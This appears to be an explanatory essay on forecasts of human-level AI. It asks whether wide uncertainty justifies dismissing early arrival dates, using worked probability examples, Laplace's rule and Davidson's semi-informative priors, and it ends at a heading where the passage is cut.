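# Wide uncertainty in forecasts of human-level AI, and whether it justifies rejecting early dates

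## What a forecast of human-level AI says, and three ways to reject one

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares forecasts from the two ends of the debate. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median forecast for the full automation of remote work. Many forecasters' own estimates also span a similarly wide range of dates.

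Some people conclude that they can dismiss short-range predictions, which put human-level AI, or AI with comparably large effects, within about ten years of when they are made. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what such a forecast claims and on what dismissing it means.

### Reading a timeline

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. The forecaster spreads 100% over the coming years, puts more on the years that seem more likely, and may leave some for the far future or for never. Adding up the probabilities for all the years before a given date gives the cumulative probability of arrival by then. In August 2026, for instance, a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated when AI would become so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop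 using it. The member gave this a 60% chance of happening by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which leaves 20% for the five years in between and 20% for later or never.

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The peak, or mode, is the most likely year. The 80% interval, which people loosely call the error bars, runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely. Even a good forecaster should expect the actual date to fall outside that interval one time in five.

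Ord's essay contains two distributions, his own and Daniel Kokotajlo's, that show how these figures relate. Many people regard Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Futures Project, as a leading advocate of early dates.

| | Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
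| 10% likely by | 2027 | about 2029 (3 years) |
| 50% likely by | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% likely by | some time after 2050 | about 2126 (100 years) |
| Another point on the curve | 27% by the peak year, 2028 | about 20% within five years |

Both curves rise steeply and then trail off slowly to the right. Ord's median lies nine years after the early end of his interval and some 88 years before the late end, so he puts as much probability (40%) on the nine years up to 2038 as on the 88 that follow. Each year in the earlier period is therefore about ten times as likely, on average, as each year in the later one. If the probability were spread evenly over "3 to 100 years", the median would be about fifty years away instead of twelve. Ord's forecast puts between 20% and 50% of the probability on the ten years after the essay, and probably close to 50%, since his median falls only two years later.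 In July 2026 he gave the same median and roughly the same interval in an interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

No single number conveys either forecast. Kokotajlo thinks human-level AI probably will not have arrived by his peak year. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo gave his median as "four years", most listeners would hear something like three to five years. Yet Kokotajlo puts 10% on arrival within about a year and 10% on a wait of more than 25. When Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability by American presidential terms, no single term gets more than 35%: the current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. Giving Ord's own forecast as "2038" would likewise hide the one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and the one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than a century.

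This problem arose in newspaper coverage in January 2026. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that several papers had compared the peak of an old forecast with either a new median or the output of a model with every input set to its middle value. The papers were right that his forecast had moved later. His median, which was 2028 in April 2025, had moved to December 2030.

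Three months later it moved earlier by about a year and a half, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If his whole curve had shifted by that much, the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 would have risen from 50% to about 60%, on the figures Ord reports. That is a real revision, but a much smaller one than the change of date suggests.

### What counts as arrival

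The two medians in the table are eight years apart, but part of the gap may arise because Kokotajlo and Ord are forecasting different events, not because they disagree. Kokotajlo's forecast is for a demanding version of human-level AI, while Ord's is for transformative AI, meaning AI with civilisation-wide effects. Ord's essay gives several rough markers for transformative AI, including AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

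Human-level ability could come well before effects on that scale. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares a very intelligent new system to a brilliant graduate who still lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He guesses that acquiring them might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Even a single forecaster can have different dates for different milestones. In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In April, his median for AI at the level of top experts in nearly everything was around the middle of 2029. A forecast can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.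 Someone who expects governments to step in could accept every number and still expect later dates.

The companies that build these systems do not share a definition either. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"; 吴, 2026) compares their definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk. Google DeepMind grades AGI on five levels, by how well and how widely a system performs. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) observes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

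Some people think human-level AI already exists. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" already exist; Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

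As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems have settled long-open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are much less dependable when a task is long and its goal is unclear. According to 吴, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

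People can disagree about whether an AI system has mastered even a fixed test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal itself. The same model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both results are genuine, so a forecaster who had named "mastery of ARC-AGI-3" as the threshold would now have to say which one counted.

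Ord responds by comparing human-level AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers looking up at it can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud or above it, and can pack ropes for inside and cameras for above, even though they won't be able to name the step at which they enter the cloud. He thinks we are already in the first of the mist. So a vague threshold is still useful for planning from a distance, but it becomes less useful as we approach it.

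Forecasters have used sharper definitions, such as AI that could replace 99% of the jobs people now do entirely remotely. But then the date may depend on the hardest 1% of those jobs, some of which might stay with people for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with how much AI is changing the world. Vagueness in the definition therefore widens any honest forecast somewhat. This uncertainty is separate from ignorance about the pace of progress, and by itself it gives no reason to favour late dates. A reader who thinks the threshold is lower than the forecaster does has reason to expect an earlier date.

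### Three things "rejecting" can mean

Someone who rejects the prediction that human-level AI will arrive within ten years may give it a probability near zero, decline to give it any probability, or decline to act on it whatever its probability. People switch between these positions in conversation and cite wide error bars in support of all three, but each needs its own justification.

A probability near zero is a strong claim about the world, and it needs equally strong evidence or argument. The starting point is a prior, the probability someone holds before considering the evidence. If a household has a fire on one evening in a thousand, 0.1% is a sensible prior for a fire tonight, before anybody smells smoke or hears an alarm.

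Priors often come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. A couple estimating how long their new kitchen will take could use their neighbours' kitchens or all building work in the street. The two sets will give different answers, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. The choice is even harder for human-level AI. The reference class could be past predictions about AI, many of which failed, or technologies that attracted enormous investment, or events that have never happened.

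Evidence then moves the prior, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Say the smoke alarm sounds on 90% of evenings with a fire and, thanks to burnt toast, on 3% of evenings without one. The ratio is 30. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

so odds of 1 to 999 become 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. The alarm is strong evidence, and a fire is still unlikely, because the prior was so low. With a prior of 10%, the same alarm would have raised the probability to about 77%.

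The AI Futures Project reasons this way about researchers at AI companies who expect AI to take over programming by 2029. If nobody at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count at least a little in its favour. The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how often such researchers would be optimistic anyway. If the chance of finding some optimists were 95% when the early date is right and 80% when it is wrong, the ratio would be about 1.2 and the evidence would hardly matter.

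Some people have argued explicitly for very low probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* lists conditions for AGI to arrive, such as enough computing power becoming available at $25 an hour, then estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. Multiplying many probabilities gives a small result even when each is fairly high. Ten conditions at 60% each, for example, give 0.6%. A critic replied that the list required too much, because it included AI learning as quickly as a person, and AI would probably be transformative well before that. This is the right sort of argument to have because each side can point to the step it disputes. Merely calling an early date unlikely is a weaker claim. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rates Anthropic's prediction very unlikely to come true, but still gives it a probability of around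 6%, well above zero.

People who decline to give any probability are making a claim about forecasters. Their best argument concerns calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, and anyone can check this within a few months. Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI that way, because it will arrive at most once. A sceptic can therefore reasonably ask how much to trust "27% by 2028" from someone without a long record on comparable questions.

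Ord partly agrees. He thinks "we don't know" is the best short summary of when AI will arrive, but he still gives figures because he thinks the phrase understates what forecasters know. Whoever is right, a person who holds that nobody can put a probability on arrival by 2036 cannot consistently call it improbable.

Whether it is reasonable not to act also depends on what is at stake, what preparation costs, and whether it would help. A household buys fire insurance at a probability far below 6%, and someone might reasonably do nothing about a likely event that no effort could change. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance of the nearby volcano erupting next year, and carries on as if it will not because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The mayor treats uncertainty as permission to pick the outcome he prefers. He in effect acts on a probability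 of zero without defending it, disputing the 20%, or showing that an evacuation plan would be too expensive or useless.

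## Whether wider error bars make an early date less likely

Wide error bars can still leave a large probability on early dates. More than nine tenths of the length of Ord's 80% interval lies over ten years away, but he probably puts close to half of his probability on the first ten years. This is easy to forget when looking at the interval, which helps explain why many people conclude that human-level AI will not arrive soon because experts cannot say when it will arrive.

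The inference relies on a general claim, that widening a forecast makes an early date less likely. Arithmetic can test it.

### What widening does to the early years

Suppose a forecaster's median for human-level AI is 20 years from now and her distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. She then considers a wait of under 10 years, half her median, as likely as a wait of over 40 years, twice her median. Her distribution has roughly the same lopsided shape as Ord's and Kokotajlo's.

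A single number, the spread parameter σ, sets the width. The chance of arrival within t years is

Φ(ln(t ÷ 20) ÷ σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For five years, ln(5 ÷ 20) is −1.39. Dividing by a σ of 0.5 gives −2.77, and only 0.3% of the bell curve lies below that point. Dividing by 1.5 gives −0.92, and 18% lies below that.

| Spread parameter | 80% interval | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 40 years | After more than 100 years |
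|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 to 38 years | 0.3% | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 6 to 72 years | 8% | 24% | 76% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 to 137 years | 18% | 32% | 68% | 14% |

Tripling the spread makes arrival within five years about sixty times as likely. So a sceptic who tells the forecaster in the top row that she is overconfident is in effect asking her to give the early date a higher probability. Her median stays at 20 years, so half of her probability must still fall within those 20 years, and widening the spread moves probability from the middle towards both ends.

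Widening the spread raises the chance of arrival by a given date only if that date is before the median. For later dates it lowers the chance, as the 40-year column shows. For someone whose median is three years, widening the spread from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the chance of arrival within five years from 85% to 63%.

Widening a forecast only on the late side does make an early date less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 50 years, and impossible afterwards. He gives 10% to the next five years. If he stretches the same flat distribution over 200 years, the next five get 2.5%. The early date is now a quarter as likely, which seems to support the sceptic, but the median has also moved from 25 years to 100, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years has risen from zero to 75%. The forecaster needs a reason beyond modesty for such a large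 new claim.

A forecaster can also widen her error bars by stretching only the second half of her curve, perhaps because she has realised that a war or a ban could delay AI by a century. This does not change the probability of early arrival. The effect of wider error bars therefore depends on which part of the curve moves, so advice to widen them is incomplete unless it specifies that part.

In practice, much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. Suppose half the experts a reader trusts give an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and the other half give a 10% chance. If she weights the two groups equally, her distribution is very wide but still puts a 45% chance on arrival within ten years.

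### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander named the mistake of arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, "it'll be fine." The argument fails for AI timelines because not knowing when human-level AI will arrive is no more reason to rule out an early date than a late one. Alexander writes that people had reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and that AI had moved faster since 2017 than most of them expected. The speed of progress does not by itself prove their reasoning bad, since good reasoning can still produce a wrong forecast.

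He was criticizing a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Cowen was writing about existential risk, here the danger that AI destroys humanity, rather than about dates. He leaned early on timing, since he thought AI would end a lifetime without radical technological change "probably pretty soon". Anyone who cites him against short-range predictions is using the form of his argument to oppose his own view of the timing.

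Cowen argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring, and that nobody now can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He calls disaster from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and says that its being on a par with the others should not impress anyone much.

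Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of this and tried three.

One argument against high estimates of the risk from AI appeals to base rates. It holds that very few things have threatened to kill humanity, so a high estimate needs strong arguments, which nobody has under such deep uncertainty. Alexander replies by imagining that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, and nobody would conclude that the ship is harmless just because they had no idea what it would do. For AI, the base rate depends on which past events people choose for comparison. None of a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier one disappeared each time, which suggests 100%. Both comparisons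 have problems, because no earlier invention could make plans of its own, and some of the earlier species may simply have evolved into the later ones.

Alexander reports that readers of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and say the only way to win is not to play. Arguments about dates can go the same way. A sceptic can cite fusion power, which researchers have pursued for some seventy years without a commercial plant, while an enthusiast can cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which governments funded heavily and achieved within a decade.

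Refusing to use reference classes is probably too strong a response, and Alexander himself uses base rates for easier questions, such as whether an untested drug cures cancer. He does show that the choice of reference class needs an argument. A reader who cannot decide between a class that implies 2% and one that implies 40% should settle on a probability in between, 21% if she trusts them equally, rather than default to 2% because she is unsure.

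Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely suggests another version of the argument, in which death is one of a hundred ways things could go and so has a 1% chance. Alexander lists what the aliens might want, from studying humanity to buying uranium for their reactor, and notes that with a longer list he could get the risk below 0.5%. The method fails because the items on the list are neither equally specific nor equally likely. People sometimes make a similar mistake with dates, doubting that human-level AI will arrive in the next few years because it is unlikely to arrive in any particular year. But a forecast that gives each of the next ten years only a 3.5% chance gives the decade a 35% chance.

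The remaining version is a rule that anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, when doctors found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. A person without proof either way still has to make a best guess. Alexander's guess for a statement she knows nothing about is 50%, but that rule alone cannot produce a date.

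### What Cowen's argument supports

Cowen's full case is stronger than the passages Alexander quotes, which leave out much of it. Cowen favours work on making AI systems safe and has funded some of it. He expects great upheavals, both good and bad, rather than claiming that everything will be fine, and he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

His most interesting point is that people who reason about the future from a blank slate will grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, whatever the truth is. He writes that it is easier to destroy than to create, so a story in which everything goes wrong is short and clear, while nobody can describe in advance how a transformed society would hold together. Persuasive arguments for disaster would therefore be almost as likely to exist in a safe world as in a dangerous one, so hearing them should change our estimate of the danger only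 a little.

Detailed scenarios call for caution, including scenarios about dates. A vivid month-by-month account of how human-level AI arrives in 2028 can persuade people more than its evidence warrants, and so can a careful list of obstacles that delay it until 2070. In both cases, this is a reason to stay near the probability one started with, but not a reason to start with a low one.

In Marginal Revolution, Cowen also answers the objection that nobody would board a plane under radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the stability Americans have known is ending anyway and that American power is also under strain. A society that held AI back would lose its benefits, including help against other existential risks, and might leave the lead to China. If every option is deeply uncertain, uncertainty about AI is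 not enough reason to reject it.

That argument does not commit the fallacy. It could succeed even if the risk were large, as long as the alternatives were worse. Its weak point is that Cowen considers few alternatives. He compares going ahead to stopping or slowing down, but says little about going ahead with stricter precautions and dismisses international agreement in a few lines.

He goes too far when he calls the danger "distant", which is itself a forecast. Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, asks whether "distant possibility" means 33%, 5 to 10% or 1%, and suspects that people use the phrase to sound open-minded without defending a number. People arguing about timelines often use "not soon" in the same way.

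### The argument from entropy

Another argument from uncertainty to a late date uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a list of years with probabilities p, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the years. If the years are equally likely, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of years, so a flat forecast over 50 years has an entropy of 5.6 bits and one over 200 years has 7.6 bits.

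Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives the argument to an invented character called Humbali in order to attack it. The dialogue is mostly about a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that put the median for transformative AI at about 2050, using comparisons with biology that Yudkowsky rejects. He declines to name a year of his own but admits that he behaves like someone whose median falls well before 2050. Humbali reasons from there:

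1. Anyone with an earlier median packs more probability into each of the years before 2050, so his distribution has lower entropy.
2. Lower entropy means more confidence.
3. Yudkowsky might be wrong, and to the extent that he might, he should be less confident and move towards maximum entropy.
4. He should therefore move his median later.

Yudkowsky replies by taking the advice further. He considers a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away, perhaps because our species has gone about that long without building human-level AI and the forecaster expects the wait to last as long again. This forecaster's distribution has enormous entropy, and Humbali agrees that he is, if anything, too unconfident. Yet a median that far off implies a 98 to 99% probability that human-level AI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. The chance that it does arrive in that time is 1% if the distribution is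 flat over 100,000 years, 1.4% if the yearly chance is constant, and 2% if the forecast depends only on the length of the wait so far. Humbali admits that he would call someone overconfident for announcing 99% confidence that nobody will build it before the year 3000.

So a forecaster whose distribution over years has high entropy can still be extremely confident about a question people care about. A simpler problem is that entropy can rise while the median moves earlier. A forecaster might think arrival equally likely in each year from 20 to 40 years ahead and impossible before then. If somebody persuades her that she had no good grounds for ruling out the first 20 years, and she spreads her forecast evenly over all 40, her entropy rises by exactly one bit and her median drops from 30 years to 20. Each row of the lognormal table also has more entropy than the row above it, with the same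 median and a higher chance of arrival within five years.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection to the phrase "maximum entropy." Entropy has a definite value only after someone has decided which ranges of possibilities count as equal. This is easy for a shuffled pack of cards, because relabelling the cards changes nothing that matters. But reversing the order of years would change the situation completely, so no such symmetry makes it natural to count years as equal. Over unlimited time, entropy also has no maximum, because spreading the probability over more years can always raise it.

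The choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose a forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive between one and 100 years from now. A distribution spread evenly over those years has a median of about 50 years and gives a 4% chance of arrival within five years. If the forecaster instead treats equal ratios as equal, so that going from one year to two is as big a step as going from 50 to 100, the flattest distribution has a median of 10 years and gives a 35% chance of arrival within five. Each distribution has maximum entropy by its own measure, so a forecaster trying to be as uncertain as possible could choose either.

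Humbali eventually retreats to saying that a median about 30 years away, with a spread over the next century, is about as uncertain as anybody could realistically be. Someone with a later median would be claiming that AI probably won't come within 30 years, and someone with an earlier one that it probably will, and both sound overconfident to him. He is now judging other people's humility by how close their forecasts are to his own, which Yudkowsky regards as one more guess. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that a timeline centred on the 2050s, like his, no longer seems plausible.

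Yudkowsky wrote both parts of the dialogue, and some readers complained that he had given himself a stupid opponent. He says that Open Philanthropy never argued like Humbali, and that the character grew out of meeting someone who was puzzled that he had not moved at all towards its estimate. That person may have had a better argument in mind, one that does not rely on entropy. If careful people study a question and reach a later date, their conclusion is some evidence for a later date. The strength of this evidence depends on how they reached their conclusion and on who else one counts. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky asks why he should defer to this group when he could instead poll everybody on Earth.

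### When self-doubt should move a forecast later

A forecaster who suspects she is wrong would do better to ask what she would believe if she were wrong. The longest answer of this kind came from Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, in a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, and Yudkowsky works there, so he is not a neutral judge, but his argument does not depend on the dialogue. He sorts a forecaster's possible errors into three kinds.

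A forecaster who learns that she misread some evidence should undo the change it caused, which takes her back to her prior. For example, a benchmark result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her probability of human-level AI within ten years from 20% to 43%. If she then learned that the model had seen the answers in training, she should return to 20%. Undoing a change like this often makes a forecast less certain, but it can also make it more certain. Someone who thinks he saw an object fall upwards should be very unsure about gravity, but once he learns that it was a trick, he can again confidently predict that dropped phones fall.

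Or she may have miscalculated, by misjudging how well the evidence fits each hypothesis or how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. If she doesn't know which way she tends to err, and so can't correct for it directly, she can treat the evidence as weaker than she had thought, which again moves her towards her prior. Soares warns against going further and making every hypothesis equally likely out of modesty, because that would leave her unable to learn. Someone who treats all sequences of coin tosses as equally probable will still put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% after a hundred heads in a row.

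Soares thinks people constantly fail to consider the hypothesis that turns out to be true. They cannot list the ideas they have not had, but they can often say something about what those ideas would have in common. Wider error bars are right here because they allow for surprises, but those surprises may be more likely to shift the date in one direction than the other. Soares thinks they make dates before 2050 more likely, because the first human-level systems will probably use computing power in a way that makes comparisons with the brain irrelevant.

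That last step is open to dispute, because missing ideas can make an early date either less or more likely. A forecaster who has worked out a sequence of steps to human-level AI has probably overlooked some, and an extra step can only delay arrival by that route. If she has considered only one route, she has probably also overlooked others, which can only bring arrival forward. Suppose she gives her route a 20% chance of succeeding within ten years. An overlooked step with a 70% chance of being finished in time lowers this to 14%, while an overlooked route with an independent 10% chance raises the overall chance to 28%. Which omission matters more depends on how she made the forecast.

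Doubt about a whole model works through an average. If w is her trust in the model, the probability she should report is

w × (the model's probability) + (1 − w) × (her probability if the model is worthless).

Suppose a forecaster trusts her model 70%, and without it would put 25% on arrival within ten years. If the model gives 90%, she should report about 70%. If it gives 3%, she should report about 10%. The same doubt lowers the first forecast and raises the second because it moves both toward her fallback of 25%. Doubting a model therefore makes a forecast later only if the fallback is later than the model, and Humbali assumes that everyone's fallback is late. If the forecaster's published distribution already allows for the chance that her model is wrong, flattening it again counts the same doubt twice.

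Self-doubt is therefore most relevant to people who are confident of an early date. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with someone who largely accepts the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, Tsvi argues that AGI is not extremely likely to come in under ten years. He worries that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes that soon. Someone could accept all of this as an objection to a 90% chance of AGI within ten years and still believe the chance is 40%.

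A forecaster's own record can be another reason to move a forecast later. In 1999 a teenage Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he says that he now makes his forecasts a little later than his first impression, because things seem to take longer than he guesses. He was correcting for an error whose direction he had observed, which did not require moving towards 2050 or any other particular year. A forecaster whose past estimates were mostly too late would have the same reason to move earlier.

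## What to believe when the only evidence is that it has not happened yet

A forecaster who stops trusting her model has to fall back on what she would believe without it. Suppose she sets aside every specific method, including trends in computing power, comparisons with the brain and the opinions of researchers. She then knows only that people have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956 and, on most definitions, have not succeeded. People who dismiss short-range predictions often assume that she should then put the probability of human-level AI in the next ten years close to zero, and that the whole burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who expects it early.

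### Ignorance gives more than one answer

The oldest rule for such cases is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The result depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities. Dividing the future into "within ten years" and "later or never" gives early arrival a probability of 50%, which falls to 33% if "later" and "never" are counted separately.

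Dividing the possible dates more finely doesn't help, because the probability still depends on how the forecaster divides them. Suppose she is sure that human-level AI is between 1 and 1,000 years away. If she treats all years as equally likely, she gives arrival within ten years a probability of about 1%. If she treats the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years as equally likely, she gives it 33%.

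A forecaster could also start from the speed of progress. If the wait is between 1 and 1,000 years, average progress is between 100% and 0.1% of the remaining distance each year. Any speed above 10% a year brings human-level AI within ten years, so if she spreads her probability evenly over the speeds, she gets about a 90% chance of arrival in that time.

Speed and waiting time describe the same fact, so someone ignorant of one is also ignorant of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate science, where ice that falls more slowly stays in a cloud longer. A modeller who spreads probability evenly over the times therefore spreads it unevenly over the speeds. Likewise, a sceptic who arrives at 1% has made the substantial assumption that human-level AI is as likely to arrive in the last decade of the thousand years as in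 the next one.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The forecaster's evidence is seventy years of failure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to use such a record by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day and that, before any sunrises are observed, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n sunrises in n days, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as if the observer had begun with one imaginary success and one failure. Laplace counted 5,000 years of history, or about 1.8 million sunrises, and the philosopher of science John Norton recounts that Laplace expressed the result as a wager.

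For AI, the record consists of failures, so the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 72. To find the chance for ten years, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failing in each:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for arrival within ten years.

In 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI in the first year of trying and a 91% chance within the first ten, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have believed. This is Davidson's main objection to the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He also objects that the result depends on the unit of time, which it shouldn't. Counting in months would have raised the 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year steps would have lowered it to 83%.

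Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a correction for spans of time. If something has not happened in n years, the corrected rule gives it a k/(n + k) chance of happening in the next k years. After seventy years, that is 12.5% for the next ten years, so the choice of time unit hardly matters. The result still depends on how Laplace described ignorance about p, which was to spread probability evenly over its possible values. A contributor to *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that one could spread probability evenly over the odds instead. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance about p, gives about 6%.

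Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next k is

k ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + k).

An f of 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. In the table, n is 70 and k is 10.

| Chance in the first year (f) | Success 50% likely within | Chance for the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance for the next ten years, after 70 failures |
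|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected success at once. They barely change the forecast of someone who expected the search to take a thousand years, because she expected those failures. No value of f gives more than 12.5% for the next decade, so a forecaster with no other evidence has good reason to reject high probabilities. But the record of failure does very little to justify a very low one. Someone who now gives 0.9% for the next decade would have given 1.0% for a decade before anybody had failed, so her forecast is low mainly because of her starting assumption.

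### How Davidson chose his inputs

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly update on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they use, and whether they have succeeded. This person knows how research projects usually go but nothing about how AI works, so Davidson calls the resulting forecast "semi-informative".

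He chose f by looking at reference classes. The one he trusts most consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he assumed lower odds than it suggests, and his cautious estimate was a 25% chance of success within a century, or an f of about 1/300. Another class, developments that transformed work and society as a whole, is rarer. Assuming there have been two in history, he put f below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, but he thinks they resemble AGI least. He also kept f below about 1/100 because higher values, applied to other ambitious technologies, would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess,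 and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

With an f of 1/300 and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2036 is 4%. A later start raises the chance because it counts fewer failures. With an f of 1/100, the chance is 9% if the start is 1956 and 12% if it is 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

A sceptic could instead say that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting all those years as failures lowers the figure to 0.2%. Davidson objects that an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the figure is 4 to 5%.

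The choice of what counts as a trial makes more difference. Time alone doesn't produce AI, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial, which gave a central estimate of 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system gave 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many trials. The estimate based on computing power is also the most speculative, because it relies partly on the comparisons with biology that Yudkowsky rejects.

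Davidson then averaged over the different units and start dates and assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036, and aggressive ones gave 18%. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. This is the closest of his figures to a ten-year forecast made today.

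In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, used the original estimates to argue about the burden of proof. He concluded that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because the history of AI is short and investment is rising rapidly. That is a reasonable use of the estimates. An 8% chance is no reason to expect early arrival, but ordinary evidence can raise it substantially. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would bring it to 47%.

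### Objections to the method

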